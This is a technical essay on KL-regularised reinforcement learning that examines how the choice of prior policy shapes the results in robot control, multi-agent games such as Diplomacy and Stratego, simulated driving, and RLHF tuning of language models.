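The prior's mathematical form matters as well as its inputs. Most of these priors are Gaussian, with a single most likely action. In an example from Tirumala and colleagues, an agent must choose −1 or +1 depending on whether a light is on, but the prior can't observe the light. The ideal prior has peaks at −1 and +1, while the best Gaussian centres on 0, which is never the right action.

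Suppose the agent's policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 around the correct value. It then diverges from the two-peaked prior by ln 2, or 0.7 nats, and from the best Gaussian by 2.3 nats. To allow several peaks, Tirumala and colleagues built a two-level prior that first draws a hidden variable and then an action that depends on it. On a box-moving task, the agent's average divergence was 2.64 with this prior and 11.35 with a single Gaussian.

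### False certainty away from the demonstrations

A Gaussian prior that covers two peaks is too wide and gives the agent too little guidance, while one that is too narrow can stop it from learning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies priors fitted to recordings of an expert. A neural network takes in the state and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over actions, and training makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible.

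This training fits the variance only in states the expert visited, and the network extrapolates elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues studied a simulated hand that opens a door and found that the variance was small near the demonstrations and fell to almost zero away from them, rather than rising as one might hope. The prior was therefore most certain where it had no data. Adding an entropy bonus when fitting the network did not prevent this, and averaging several networks only partly prevented it.

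For a single action dimension, let the agent's policy have mean μ and variance σ², and let the prior have mean μ0 and variance σ0². Then

KL(π||π0) = log(σ0/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ0)² )/(2σ0²) − 1/2

Moving the agent's mean by 0.5 therefore adds 0.25/(2σ0²) nats. The table shows this increase for three prior variances. It also shows the slope of the log prior at that distance, 0.5/σ0², which enters the training updates directly.

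| Prior variance | Divergence added by moving the mean 0.5 | Slope of the log prior | How far a reward slope of 10 moves the optimal mean at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 nats | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 nats | 50 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 125 nats | 500 | 0.01 |

Penalties add up across independent dimensions, so moving each of a quadruped's eight motors by 0.5 gives a total penalty of 100 nats at a variance of 0.01.

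The last column comes from multiplying the Gaussian prior by the exponentiated reward. If reward rises with the action at a constant rate g, the optimal policy is a Gaussian with the prior's variance and a mean of μ0 + gσ0²/β. A better training algorithm might cope with exploding slopes, but even an agent that found its optimal policy exactly would hardly move from a falsely certain prior. A Gaussian prior satisfies the support condition because it gives every action a positive density, but this helps little when a useful action is 15 standard deviations from its mean.

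To isolate the effect of variance, Rudner and colleagues took a prior whose mean action achieved 60% of the best performance, kept that mean fixed, and set the variance to a constant 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients grew enormously, and the agent learned more slowly or its performance collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

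### A prior that becomes less certain with distance

Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action from the expert's demonstrations in similar states. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and rises to a large default value far from them, so the penalty holds the agent close to the expert where the expert's behaviour is known and lets it explore elsewhere.

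With 25 demonstrations of the door task and a reward given only for success, the new agent opened the door 90% of the time within 100,000 steps of practice. The strongest earlier method, AWAC, needed about four times as many steps. On three walking and running tasks, the agent beat every method in the comparison.

A further test on the door task gave every prior the same mean, taken from the Gaussian process, which by itself opened the door about 80% of the time. With variances from standard neural-network methods, which were too low in the wrong places, agents reached at most 20% success and then got worse. With the Gaussian process's own variance, success rose to nearly 100%.

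The neural-network priors already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so a simple floor is not enough. At that variance, moving one motor by 0.5 still adds 12.5 nats to the KL penalty. Raising the floor would also make the prior less informative near the demonstrations, where low variance is justified.

The problem is less severe for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. With 15 demonstrations, priors from groups of neural networks were competitive there, though the Gaussian process still did best. The Gaussian process also did as well with one demonstration as with all 15. Its main drawback is computation, which grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. A round of training on HalfCheetah took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 steps, and 47 seconds with 15,000.

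The designer also has to choose the function that measures how similar two states are. This function determines how quickly the prior's uncertainty grows away from the data. Rudner and colleagues used one suited to smooth behaviour for walking and another for the hand, where contacts make movements abrupt.

### Trusting the prior in some states and not others

A prior can also be wrong in states where it has plenty of data. In *Soft Action Priors*, Centa and Preux trained experts in 1,000 small grid worlds, then corrupted their policies to favour bad actions in a few states that the experts would probably pass through. The experts had encountered about 130 different states in training, but corrupting three made existing methods learn more slowly than an agent with no prior.

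Their remedy gives each state a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the agent's bonus of log π0(a|s), the part of the KL penalty that depends on the prior. If the prior makes one action 100 times as likely as another, a weight of 0.3 reduces the likelier action's advantage from 4.6 units of reward to 1.4. The agent learns the weights by reducing the errors in its value estimates. With three corrupted states, it still beat the agent with no prior.

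The weights differed only moderately between good and bad advice. They started at 0.5 and, with three corrupted states, averaged 0.43 in sound states and 0.30 in corrupted ones. With ten, they averaged 0.46 and 0.31. Bad advice therefore kept about two thirds of the influence of good advice, although Centa and Preux point out that weights in rarely visited states stay near their starting value.

They also tested the method on five simulated robots, using the best policy from earlier training runs as the prior. With a fixed weight, the agent made no progress on two of them. With learned weights, it beat an agent without a prior on four. The method needs value estimates, which are least accurate early in training, when the prior would be most useful. The best setting for how strongly the weights adjust also varied. Strong adjustment worked best on the two robots where a fixed weight had failed,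 and weak adjustment generally worked well where a fixed weight had succeeded.

*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) uses certainty to decide how much to rely on a hand-built controller. It expresses the controller and the learned policy as Gaussians and multiplies them, much as the optimal policy multiplies the prior by the exponentiated reward. The resulting mean is an average weighted towards the more certain of the two. If the controller recommends a speed of 0 and the policy a speed of 1, the robot aims for 0.2 when the policy's variance is four times the controller's, and for 0.8 once it has fallen to a quarter of the controller's. The policy's variance comes from ten separately initialised agents and is large in states where they disagree.

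On a navigation task, the learned policy improved on the hand-built controller by 116%, compared with 21% for an agent trained with a KL penalty. On a robot-arm task, the improvement was 282%, and the KL-regularised agent failed to learn.

The method requires ten agents instead of one, and the user still has to set a minimum standard deviation for the controller. In the navigation task, values from 0.5 to 1 worked best. With low values the controller dominated and the agent learned nothing, and above 1 the controller gave so little guidance that the agent also failed. The values that worked best correspond to quite a wide prior, since at a standard deviation of 0.5, moving the mean by 0.5 would add only half a nat to a KL penalty.

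Other methods keep the prior fixed and gradually let the agent diverge further from it during training. Rana and colleagues note that the rate is hard to choose, and the Gaussian case suggests why. The optimal mean depends on σ0²/β, so if the prior's variance is ten times too small in some states, β must fall to a tenth of its value to compensate. The same reduction weakens the prior in states where its variance was right. If the penalty falls to zero, the prior can still guide early exploration, but it affects a fully trained agent only by excluding actions to which it gives zero probability and by determining how the agent chooses among equally good actions.

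### A prior from the agent's own planner

All these methods are meant to limit the harm from a prior that doesn't improve. A robot that plans ahead can instead update its prior as it learns. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) use a planner that simulates many action sequences in a learned model of the world. It keeps the best sequences, averages them with weights proportional to the exponential of their estimated return, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action and then plans again. Some of the sequences come from a learned policy, and the KL penalty keeps that policy close to the planner's distribution over actions.

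The planner's search improves on the policy's suggestions, so this prior is more than a copy of the policy, even though it has access to everything the agent observes. Moving towards the prior can therefore make the policy better.

Serra-Gomez and colleagues compared penalty strengths on simulated humanoids and dogs from the DeepMind Control Suite and on the harder HumanoidBench tasks. At β = 0, their method reduces to the earlier TD-MPC2, which doesn't tie the policy to the planner. BMPC is the other extreme and trains the policy only to imitate the planner.

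| Method | Control Suite score | HumanoidBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (TD-MPC2) | 886 | 255 |
| β = 0.1 | 940 | 532 |
| β = 1 | 939 | 723 |
| β = 9 | 938 | 744 |
| Imitation only (BMPC) | 936 | 590 |

On the Control Suite, almost any use of the planner was enough. On HumanoidBench, the intermediate penalty strengths, β = 1 and β = 9, did best, but the 95% intervals are wide, running from 417 to 917 at β = 1 and from 261 to 868 for imitation only. The clearest gain was on a balancing task, where the score was 690 at β = 9, 87 with imitation only and 66 with no penalty.

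Running the planner for every training example would be slow, so the agent learns from stored plans. Many of these came from earlier, worse versions of the policy, and plans for similar states may conflict. Serra-Gomez and colleagues therefore fit a separate network to the stored plans and use it as the prior. Minimising the divergence of this network from the plans makes it settle on one of the conflicting plans, while minimising the divergence of the plans from the network makes it wide enough to cover them all. The wider prior helped a humanoid climb stairs when β was low but did worse on the balancing task, which requires precise movements.

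The method still needs a suitable β for each task, and the planner looks only a short way ahead because its model becomes inaccurate over longer periods. The prior also has no independent source of information, because the planner scores its candidates with the agent's own model and value estimates. An error in either can bias the policy and the prior in the same way, and the penalty would then reinforce it.

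## Diplomacy: human play as prior in a game with many equilibria

When several regularised agents act together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and therefore on their priors. The priors can then determine which of several equilibria the group settles into. A simulated robot's prior, by contrast, affects what the robot does but not how its surroundings respond.

### Two players who want to match

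A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected reward by changing only their own policy. Many games have several equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, study players who choose better actions more often, but not always, and who assume the others do the same. In the logit version of their quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/β), where r(a) is the action's expected reward given the other players' policies. This is Luce's rule again, so it assumes a uniform prior. With any other prior π0, each player's equilibrium policy is proportional to π0(a) exp(r(a)/β). Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and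 Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that their prior-based method leads to a quantal response equilibrium when every player's prior is uniform.

Suppose two players each go left or right, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the other player goes left with probability p, going left is worth p and going right is worth 1 − p. When both players have a prior of q on left, an equilibrium therefore satisfies

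log( p/(1 − p) ) = log( q/(1 − q) ) + (2p − 1)/β

| Prior on left, both players | β | Equilibrium values of P(left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02, 0.50, 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.995 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04, 0.25, 0.998 |

With a uniform prior, there is one equilibrium when β is above 0.5 and three when it is below. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, Brock and Durlauf (1995) found a similar threshold in populations where each person's choice depends on the average choice, with several equilibria once the social influence is strong enough.

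At β = 0.25, a shared prior of 0.8 on left leaves only the equilibrium in which both players mostly go left. Against a partner who went left half the time, a player with this prior would go left 80% of the time. But the partner also leans left, which makes left more rewarding and pushes each player further towards it, until both go left 99.5% of the time. Any shared prior above about 0.74 removes the other two equilibria. A designer could exceed that threshold by accident, since a uniform prior over a list that contains "left" three times and "right" once gives left 0.75.

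The players have to share the prior. If one player has a prior of 0.8 on left and the other has a uniform prior, there is still an equilibrium on the right at β = 0.25, in which the first player goes left 9% of the time and the second 4%.

Once β falls below about 0.225, there is an equilibrium in which both players usually go right, even when both have the prior of 0.8. Each overrides the prior because they expect the other to go right. At β = 0.2, each player scores about 0.65 there after the penalty, compared with 0.95 in the equilibrium on the left, but neither can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium they reach now depends on their starting policies. Players who start at the prior and repeatedly respond to each other end up on the left, and they would end up on the right only if they started by going left less than about 25% of the time.

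McKelvey and Palfrey prove that as β goes to zero, the logit equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, and that in almost all games this selects a single one. One starts with a very large β, where there is only one equilibrium, and follows it as β falls. The matching game with a uniform prior is an exception because it is symmetric, and the path stays at 0.5. With a prior of 0.8 the path leads to the left, so the selection depends on the prior.

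This also gives a modeller a lot of freedom. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without further assumptions the general theory can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game. The logit form is one such assumption, but it no longer restricts what the model can fit if the modeller is free to choose the prior. Researchers therefore have to get the prior from something other than the choices they want to explain, as in the maze studies.

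Language is one such case, because words have ordinary meanings before any conversation starts. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) describes a speaker who has to pick out one of two similar colours for a listener. In one equilibrium, "blue" refers to the target and "purple" to the other colour. In another, "purple" refers to the target and "green" to the other colour, which works just as well if both people expect it. With the words' default meanings as the prior, the paper's model favours "blue". Across four sets of human judgements, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.960, against 0.951 for a leading rival model, with each model's settings tuned for the best fit. The advantage is very small, but the model explains how two strangers can settle on the same convention.

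### Why self-play is not enough in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each turn, players write orders for all their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another unit across water, or support a neighbouring unit, including one that belongs to another player. Only one player can win, but cooperation is almost essential. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game's mixture of "teamwork and betrayal" and presents an agent trained on more than 150,000 human games. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their orders.

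Programs for chess, Go and poker became stronger than any human through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. This works in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If such a game is balanced, a player who follows an equilibrium policy will not lose on average against any opponent, including one that learned a different equilibrium. There is no such guarantee in the matching game, where a player who learned the left equilibrium and one who learned the right equilibrium almost never match.

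DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, showed the same problem in Diplomacy. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), it was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version, it learned an equilibrium very unlike human play. A single DORA among agents trained on human games did no better than average, and a single human-like agent among six DORAs lost badly.

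### Search with a human prior

Jacob and colleagues developed an algorithm called piKL that uses human play as the prior. Their Diplomacy agent chooses its orders as follows:

1. Before play, one neural network learns from human games to predict what people do. It supplies the prior π0. Another network learns to estimate how well each player stands in a given position.
2. On each turn, the agent samples up to 30 likely actions for every player from the first network. An action here is a complete set of orders for one player's units.
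3. The agent simulates the turn many times. In each round, every player draws an action with probability proportional to exp( [Q(a) + β log π0(a)]/(κ + β) ). Q(a) is the average value that the action would have had against the other players' choices in earlier rounds, and κ is a number that shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.
4. The agent averages its own policy over all the rounds and samples its real orders from the average.

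When κ reaches zero, the formula in step 3 becomes π0(a) exp(Q(a)/β), the familiar optimal policy. With β = 0, the method is an older algorithm called Hedge.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies approach an equilibrium of the regularised game. With seven players, joint play is only guaranteed to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing beforehand to a fixed policy instead of following the joint pattern. The theory therefore doesn't prove that a human prior leads to the equilibrium humans use, and evidence for that has to come from experiments.

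Jacob and colleagues tested the agents' predictions on 226 held-out human games and had each version play 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy, which is the unmodified prior. At β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a prior and predicted human orders about 6% better, so weak regularisation towards human play made the agent both stronger and more human-like. DORA predicted 29% of human orders.

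In a more varied pool of eight agents, piKL at β = 0.001 scored 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best search method without a prior. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The imitation policy scored 7.9%, well below the 14.3% that each player would get if all seven were equal.

The same paper reports similar results for chess and Go, where the standard search method already includes an implicit KL penalty. That penalty runs in the opposite direction, KL(π0||π). In chess, adding search to a network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. With suitable settings, the network with search also won more than 85% of games against the network alone. Strong human players plan ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves misses some of the effect of that planning.

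### A population of players with different β

With a single β, every player stays equally close to human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) replaces the single β with a distribution. In each simulated round, every player draws β uniformly from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, then follows the piKL formula with that value. A player who draws 0.1 stays close to human play, while one who draws 0.0001 plays almost purely for score.

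When the simulation ends, the agent plays its real orders with β = 0.0001. The seven players' scores add up to 1. If the prior makes one action 1,000 times rarer than another, the rarer action needs 0.69 more expected score to become equally likely at β = 0.1, but only 0.0007 more at β = 0.0001. The penalty hardly restricts the agent's own orders, so the human prior matters mainly because it shapes what the agent expects the other six players to do. On the first turn, the agent uses larger values of β, including 0.01 for its own orders, which makes its openings more varied and human-like.

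Bakhtin and colleagues also used this method in training. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play with a fixed human prior, so it learned to value positions assuming that play would continue in a competent and fairly human way. They trained one version, Diplodocus-Low, with β drawn from 0.0001 and 0.1, and another, Diplodocus-High, with β drawn from 0.01 and 0.1.

They then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 humans, from beginners to experts, recruited through Diplomacy mailing lists and a website. Each game had six humans and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. Everyone was anonymous, and the humans knew that one player was an agent but not which. The organisers paid participants by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion. The table gives average scores with one standard error, and ranks based on an Elo rating that adjusts for the strength of the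 opposition and the starting position.

| Agent | Use of human play | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Prior for every player | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Prior for every player | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is within the margin of error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The human who came second averaged 25% over only 13 games, and the contractor who ran the tournament wrongly ended many of the first 80 or so games early. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

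A separate test among AI agents showed clearer differences, with standard errors of about one point. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. BRBot trained with copies of the imitation policy, which made the same blunders as the original. Bakhtin and colleagues think Diplodocus did better because it modelled people as avoiding very bad moves.

The test also included an agent, DNVI, which began self-play from networks trained on human games but had no penalty for diverging from human play. It scored 15%, hardly more than DORA, and its play became less human as training went on. Starting from human play was not enough to keep it near human conventions. A KL penalty towards a fixed prior gives the agent an incentive to use those conventions throughout training.

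### Replacing the prior with the current policy

In two-player zero-sum games, researchers usually want an agent that no opponent can exploit, and a fixed prior makes this harder to achieve. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to go left half the time. If both have a prior of 0.8 on left and β = 0.25, the first player goes left 71% of the time and the second 44%. An opponent who always went right would beat the first player 71% of the time.

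One remedy is to solve the regularised game, make the solution the new prior, and repeat. In this example, the first player's probability of going left moves through 0.71, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.48 before settling at 0.5. The original prior of 0.8 does not affect the final result because the game has only one equilibrium.

Regularized Nash Dynamics, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego agent DeepNash, works in this way. A rival method, magnetic mirror descent, pulls the policy towards a "magnet" policy, or prior. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a fast solver for quantal response equilibria. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that if the magnet stays fixed, the method is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, which an opponent can still exploit. According to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information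 Games* (2026), one can recover a Nash equilibrium by letting the magnet slowly follow the policy or by gradually reducing β.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *NashPG* that repeatedly replacing the prior brings the policies strictly closer to a Nash equilibrium in every round, and that they converge to one. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, and an exact solution in each round. Their practical algorithm meets neither condition in general, so the proof does not cover it. In two-player Texas Hold'em the algorithm beat magnetic mirror descent by a clear margin, but in Liar's Dice and Battleship the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. They also found that a large β moves the solution away from the Nash equilibrium when the prior is fixed, but mostly slows learning when the prior moves.

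A moving prior can still have a lasting effect when there are several equilibria. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, examined small zero-sum games with a continuous range of equilibria. In Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck, the first player can bluff with the jack at any rate from zero to one third in equilibrium. With a uniform starting prior, self-play ended close to the most random equilibrium, with a bluffing rate of about 0.18. When Leal set the starting prior to a different equilibrium, self-play ended close to that one, even though the algorithm kept replacing the prior. Across five games, the average error was 0.007.

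Leal also varied the prior and the agent's starting policy separately. An agent that started at a bluffing rate of 0.05 with a prior at 0.30 ended at 0.30, and with the two values swapped, it ended at 0.05. This agrees with DNVI's drift in Diplomacy. In one game, control was poor near the edge of the range, where a target of 0.32 produced about 0.19. A fixed prior that was not an equilibrium also affected the result, but left the agent exploitable.

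Leal's equilibria all do equally well against a perfect opponent, so the choice among them doesn't affect a player's worst-case payoff. In the matching game or Diplomacy, a player who chooses a different equilibrium from the others can get a much lower payoff. Yu and colleagues leave games of this kind to future work because choosing an equilibrium becomes an additional problem.

Gradually reducing β during training has produced the strongest result so far in Stratego, a two-player war game with hidden pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained an agent called Ataraxos without human data. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Its prior for moves picks a movable piece at random, then one of that piece's legal moves at random. If a long-range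 scout has nine legal moves and the only other movable piece has one, this prior moves the scout half the time, while a uniform prior over moves would move it 90% of the time. When Sokota and colleagues reduced β too quickly, the agent's choices became too predictable and often easy to exploit.

### Human mistakes and human conventions

A prior learned from people includes their mistakes. If β is small, the agent can correct most of them, which is consistent with Jacob and colleagues' result at β = 0.001. But their agent considers only actions that the imitation network proposes, so it can't find a strong action that people hardly ever play, however small β is. Bakhtin and colleagues loosen this restriction by drawing the candidates from a network that keeps learning during self-play.

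Conventions are harder to correct because no player can change one alone. Suppose the two players in the matching game earn 2 for matching on the right and 1 for matching on the left. With a shared human prior of 0.8 on left and β = 0.25, players who start at the prior and respond to each other settle on the left and earn about 1 each. With a uniform prior, they settle on the right and earn about 2 each. But a newcomer who joins a population that already goes left would earn almost nothing by going right. Whether the human prior lowers reward therefore depends on whether the designer controls all the players or only one.

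*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports a trade-off in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. An agent trained without a human prior scored higher with copies of itself than an agent strongly regularised towards human play did. But the first agent's score dropped sharply when its partner was a policy that imitates humans, while the strongly regularised agent's score did not.

In driving, regularising towards human behaviour seems to reduce performance only slightly. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play, rewarding them for reaching a destination and penalising them for collisions or leaving the road. They added a KL penalty towards a policy fitted to human driving, again in the swapped direction. They then placed each trained driver among recordings of real traffic.

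| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 97.3% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the agent caused a third as many collisions as an agent trained without human data and completed as many trips. It also had fewer collisions when driving among copies of itself. The regularised agents far outperformed the human-imitating policies that served as their priors, so they did not simply inherit those policies' errors. However, a prior fitted to only 10 minutes of driving lowered the share of safe trips.

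The regularised agents took 64 time steps to finish on average, compared with 38 for agents without a prior, and went off the road slightly more often. Cornelisse and colleagues regard the slower pace as an improvement, since people want to arrive on time rather than as fast as possible. The recorded drivers can't react to the agents, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the regularised agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

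## Language models tuned to human preferences: the pretrained model as prior

A language model's prior comes mostly from text that people wrote for unrelated reasons, whereas the human priors in Diplomacy and driving came from records of people doing the task the agent had to learn. Developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, and then usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and it serves as the prior policy when developers tune the model to people's preferences.

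Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model in two stages. First, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then generates responses, and training adjusts it to maximise the reward model's score minus β times the language model's KL divergence from the prior. Here the prompt is the situation, and a complete response is a single action.

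Developers estimate the divergence by computing each generated response's log-probability under both models and subtracting one from the other, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small changes add up. If tuning makes each token of a 200-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about seven times as likely.

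According to Lambert, the first RLHF work on language models set a target divergence, much like the budget in the opening section, and adjusted β during training to stay near it. Developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β, and many drop the KL penalty when they train on checkable answers.

### Reward alone and the single best text

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training without the penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. Better exploration would not change this, because the problem lies in the optimum itself. Korbak and colleagues think a perfect reward model wouldn't help either, because nobody would want a language model that produced only one text, however good. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation,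 summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

With the KL penalty, the optimal policy becomes the Bayesian posterior described earlier. A neural network usually can't represent this posterior exactly, so tuning moves the network toward the closest distribution it can represent. Statisticians call this variational inference.

Korbak and colleagues' main practical point is that choosing a target is separate from reaching it. For a dialogue system that must never swear, the target could be the prior with all responses that contain swearing removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The developer could train a model to match this target, or sample from the original model until a response contains no swearing, like the rejection sampler described earlier. If the system behaves badly, the developer can ask whether the target was wrong or the method failed to reach it.

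They also argue that RLHF works because it matches a target, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the KL penalty ruins the model, while a method that minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and so doesn't maximise reward, does about as well as RLHF. This is a fair argument for paying attention to the target, but it doesn't show that multiplying the prior by exp(r/β) gives the right one.

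Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little guidance on setting β. It also doesn't explain an earlier finding that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during RLHF. The formula for the optimal policy partly explains this. If rewards under the prior follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy gains σ²/β in average reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ√(2KL). But this relationship compares optimal policies at different values of β, whereas the finding concerns a single model partway through training.

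### Whether the best answer is random

There is a good case against treating the posterior as the goal. For most prompts, the user wants the response that looks best given the information available to the model, and a policy that always gives that response is good enough. If the user wants ten different ideas, the developer can lower the reward for each idea that resembles the others. This seems a more direct way to get variety than keeping the policy close to the distribution of web text.

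Korbak and colleagues accept in a footnote that people may care only about the single best translation or summary, but argue that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty. They add that the most probable output is often poor, and that methods that use the whole distribution can improve on it, for example by sampling many answers to a question and choosing the most common one.

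Both replies are good reasons to keep a distribution while working out an answer, but not to pick the final answer at random. Suppose a model gives 60% to one answer and 40% to another, and these are also the chances that each is right. Sampling gives the right answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while always choosing the first answer is right 60% of the time.

A better defence of the penalty is that reward models are unreliable and the prior already contains a lot of human knowledge and judgement, so the reward only has to correct it. On this argument, a developer with a perfect reward model wouldn't need the prior, unless the language model's purpose is to reproduce what people would write, in which case matching the distribution of human writing is itself the goal. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a language model should act as a decision maker or as a model of text.

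### Two equally good answers

Suppose responses A and B to a prompt are equally good, the prior makes A 20 times as likely as B, and all other responses are much worse. By the rule for ties, tuning removes the bad responses but leaves the odds at 20 to 1, whatever β is. The tuned model gives A about 95% of the time, and someone who asks ten times has a 39% chance of seeing B at least once.

A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by about 2.7. If the pretrained model makes A 20 times as likely as B, B's reward must exceed A's by β ln 20, or about 0.30, for the two to become equally likely. An error of the same size in A's favour would raise the odds of A over B to 400 to 1.

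| β | Extra reward B needs for equal odds | Odds of A to B if A scores 0.1 more | Odds of A to B if B scores 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 22 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 54 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 440,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,100 |

At β = 1 the prior largely determines the odds, while at β = 0.01 a reward difference of 0.1 overrides it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, tests this kind of prediction in a simulation. One good answer had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but a prior probability about seven times lower. The formula predicts that the preference should switch to the higher-reward answer as β falls past 0.13, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

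Their remedy, mentioned earlier, takes the good answer z that is most likely under the prior and gives every good answer y a reward of

r(z) + β( log π0(z) − log π0(y) )

In the example, A keeps its reward and B gains 0.30. This adjustment was tested on a three-billion-parameter language model that earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, every run but one ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the prior favoured. With the adjusted rewards, many runs gave the two answers about equally often.

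The results were more mixed for a chat model tuned on open-ended requests. The ordinary version produced an average of 3.88 distinct kinds of answer per prompt and the adjusted version 4.14, with standard errors of about 0.25. With the swapped KL penalty, the adjusted figure was 4.62. The adjusted versions did not improve on a measure of differences in meaning, but they scored higher on a second reward model that was not used in training. In a search for drug molecules, the adjustment raised the number of different good candidates from 6,569 to 6,834.

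### Objective or training

The optimal policy doesn't explain every result of the test with 1 and 2. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the prior's odds between them. A run that settled on 2 was therefore not at the optimum, and a run that gave only 1 favoured 1 more strongly than the optimum does, unless the prior's odds were already extreme.

Training can widen a gap between equally good answers by itself. Suppose the prior gives A a probability of 20% and B 1%, both earn a reward of 1, and the remaining 79% belongs to a response that earns nothing. In the simplest set-up, the model stores an adjustable score for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Each training step then changes a response's score in proportion to

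π(a) ( r(a) − average reward )

A's score initially rises 20 times as fast as B's because the model produces A 20 times as often. By the time 99% of responses earn the reward, the odds of A over B have grown from 20 to 1 to about 370 to 1. A KL penalty would eventually return the odds to 20 to 1, but its effect is proportional to both β and B's current probability. It is therefore weakest when B is very rare, and a run that stops early keeps most of the gap.

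*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also analyses how the odds between outcomes change during training. It attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected reward and calls the usual explanations, poor exploration and weak regularisation, incomplete. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps falling without a KL penalty. A penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy, and it can limit learning if the starting model is weak.

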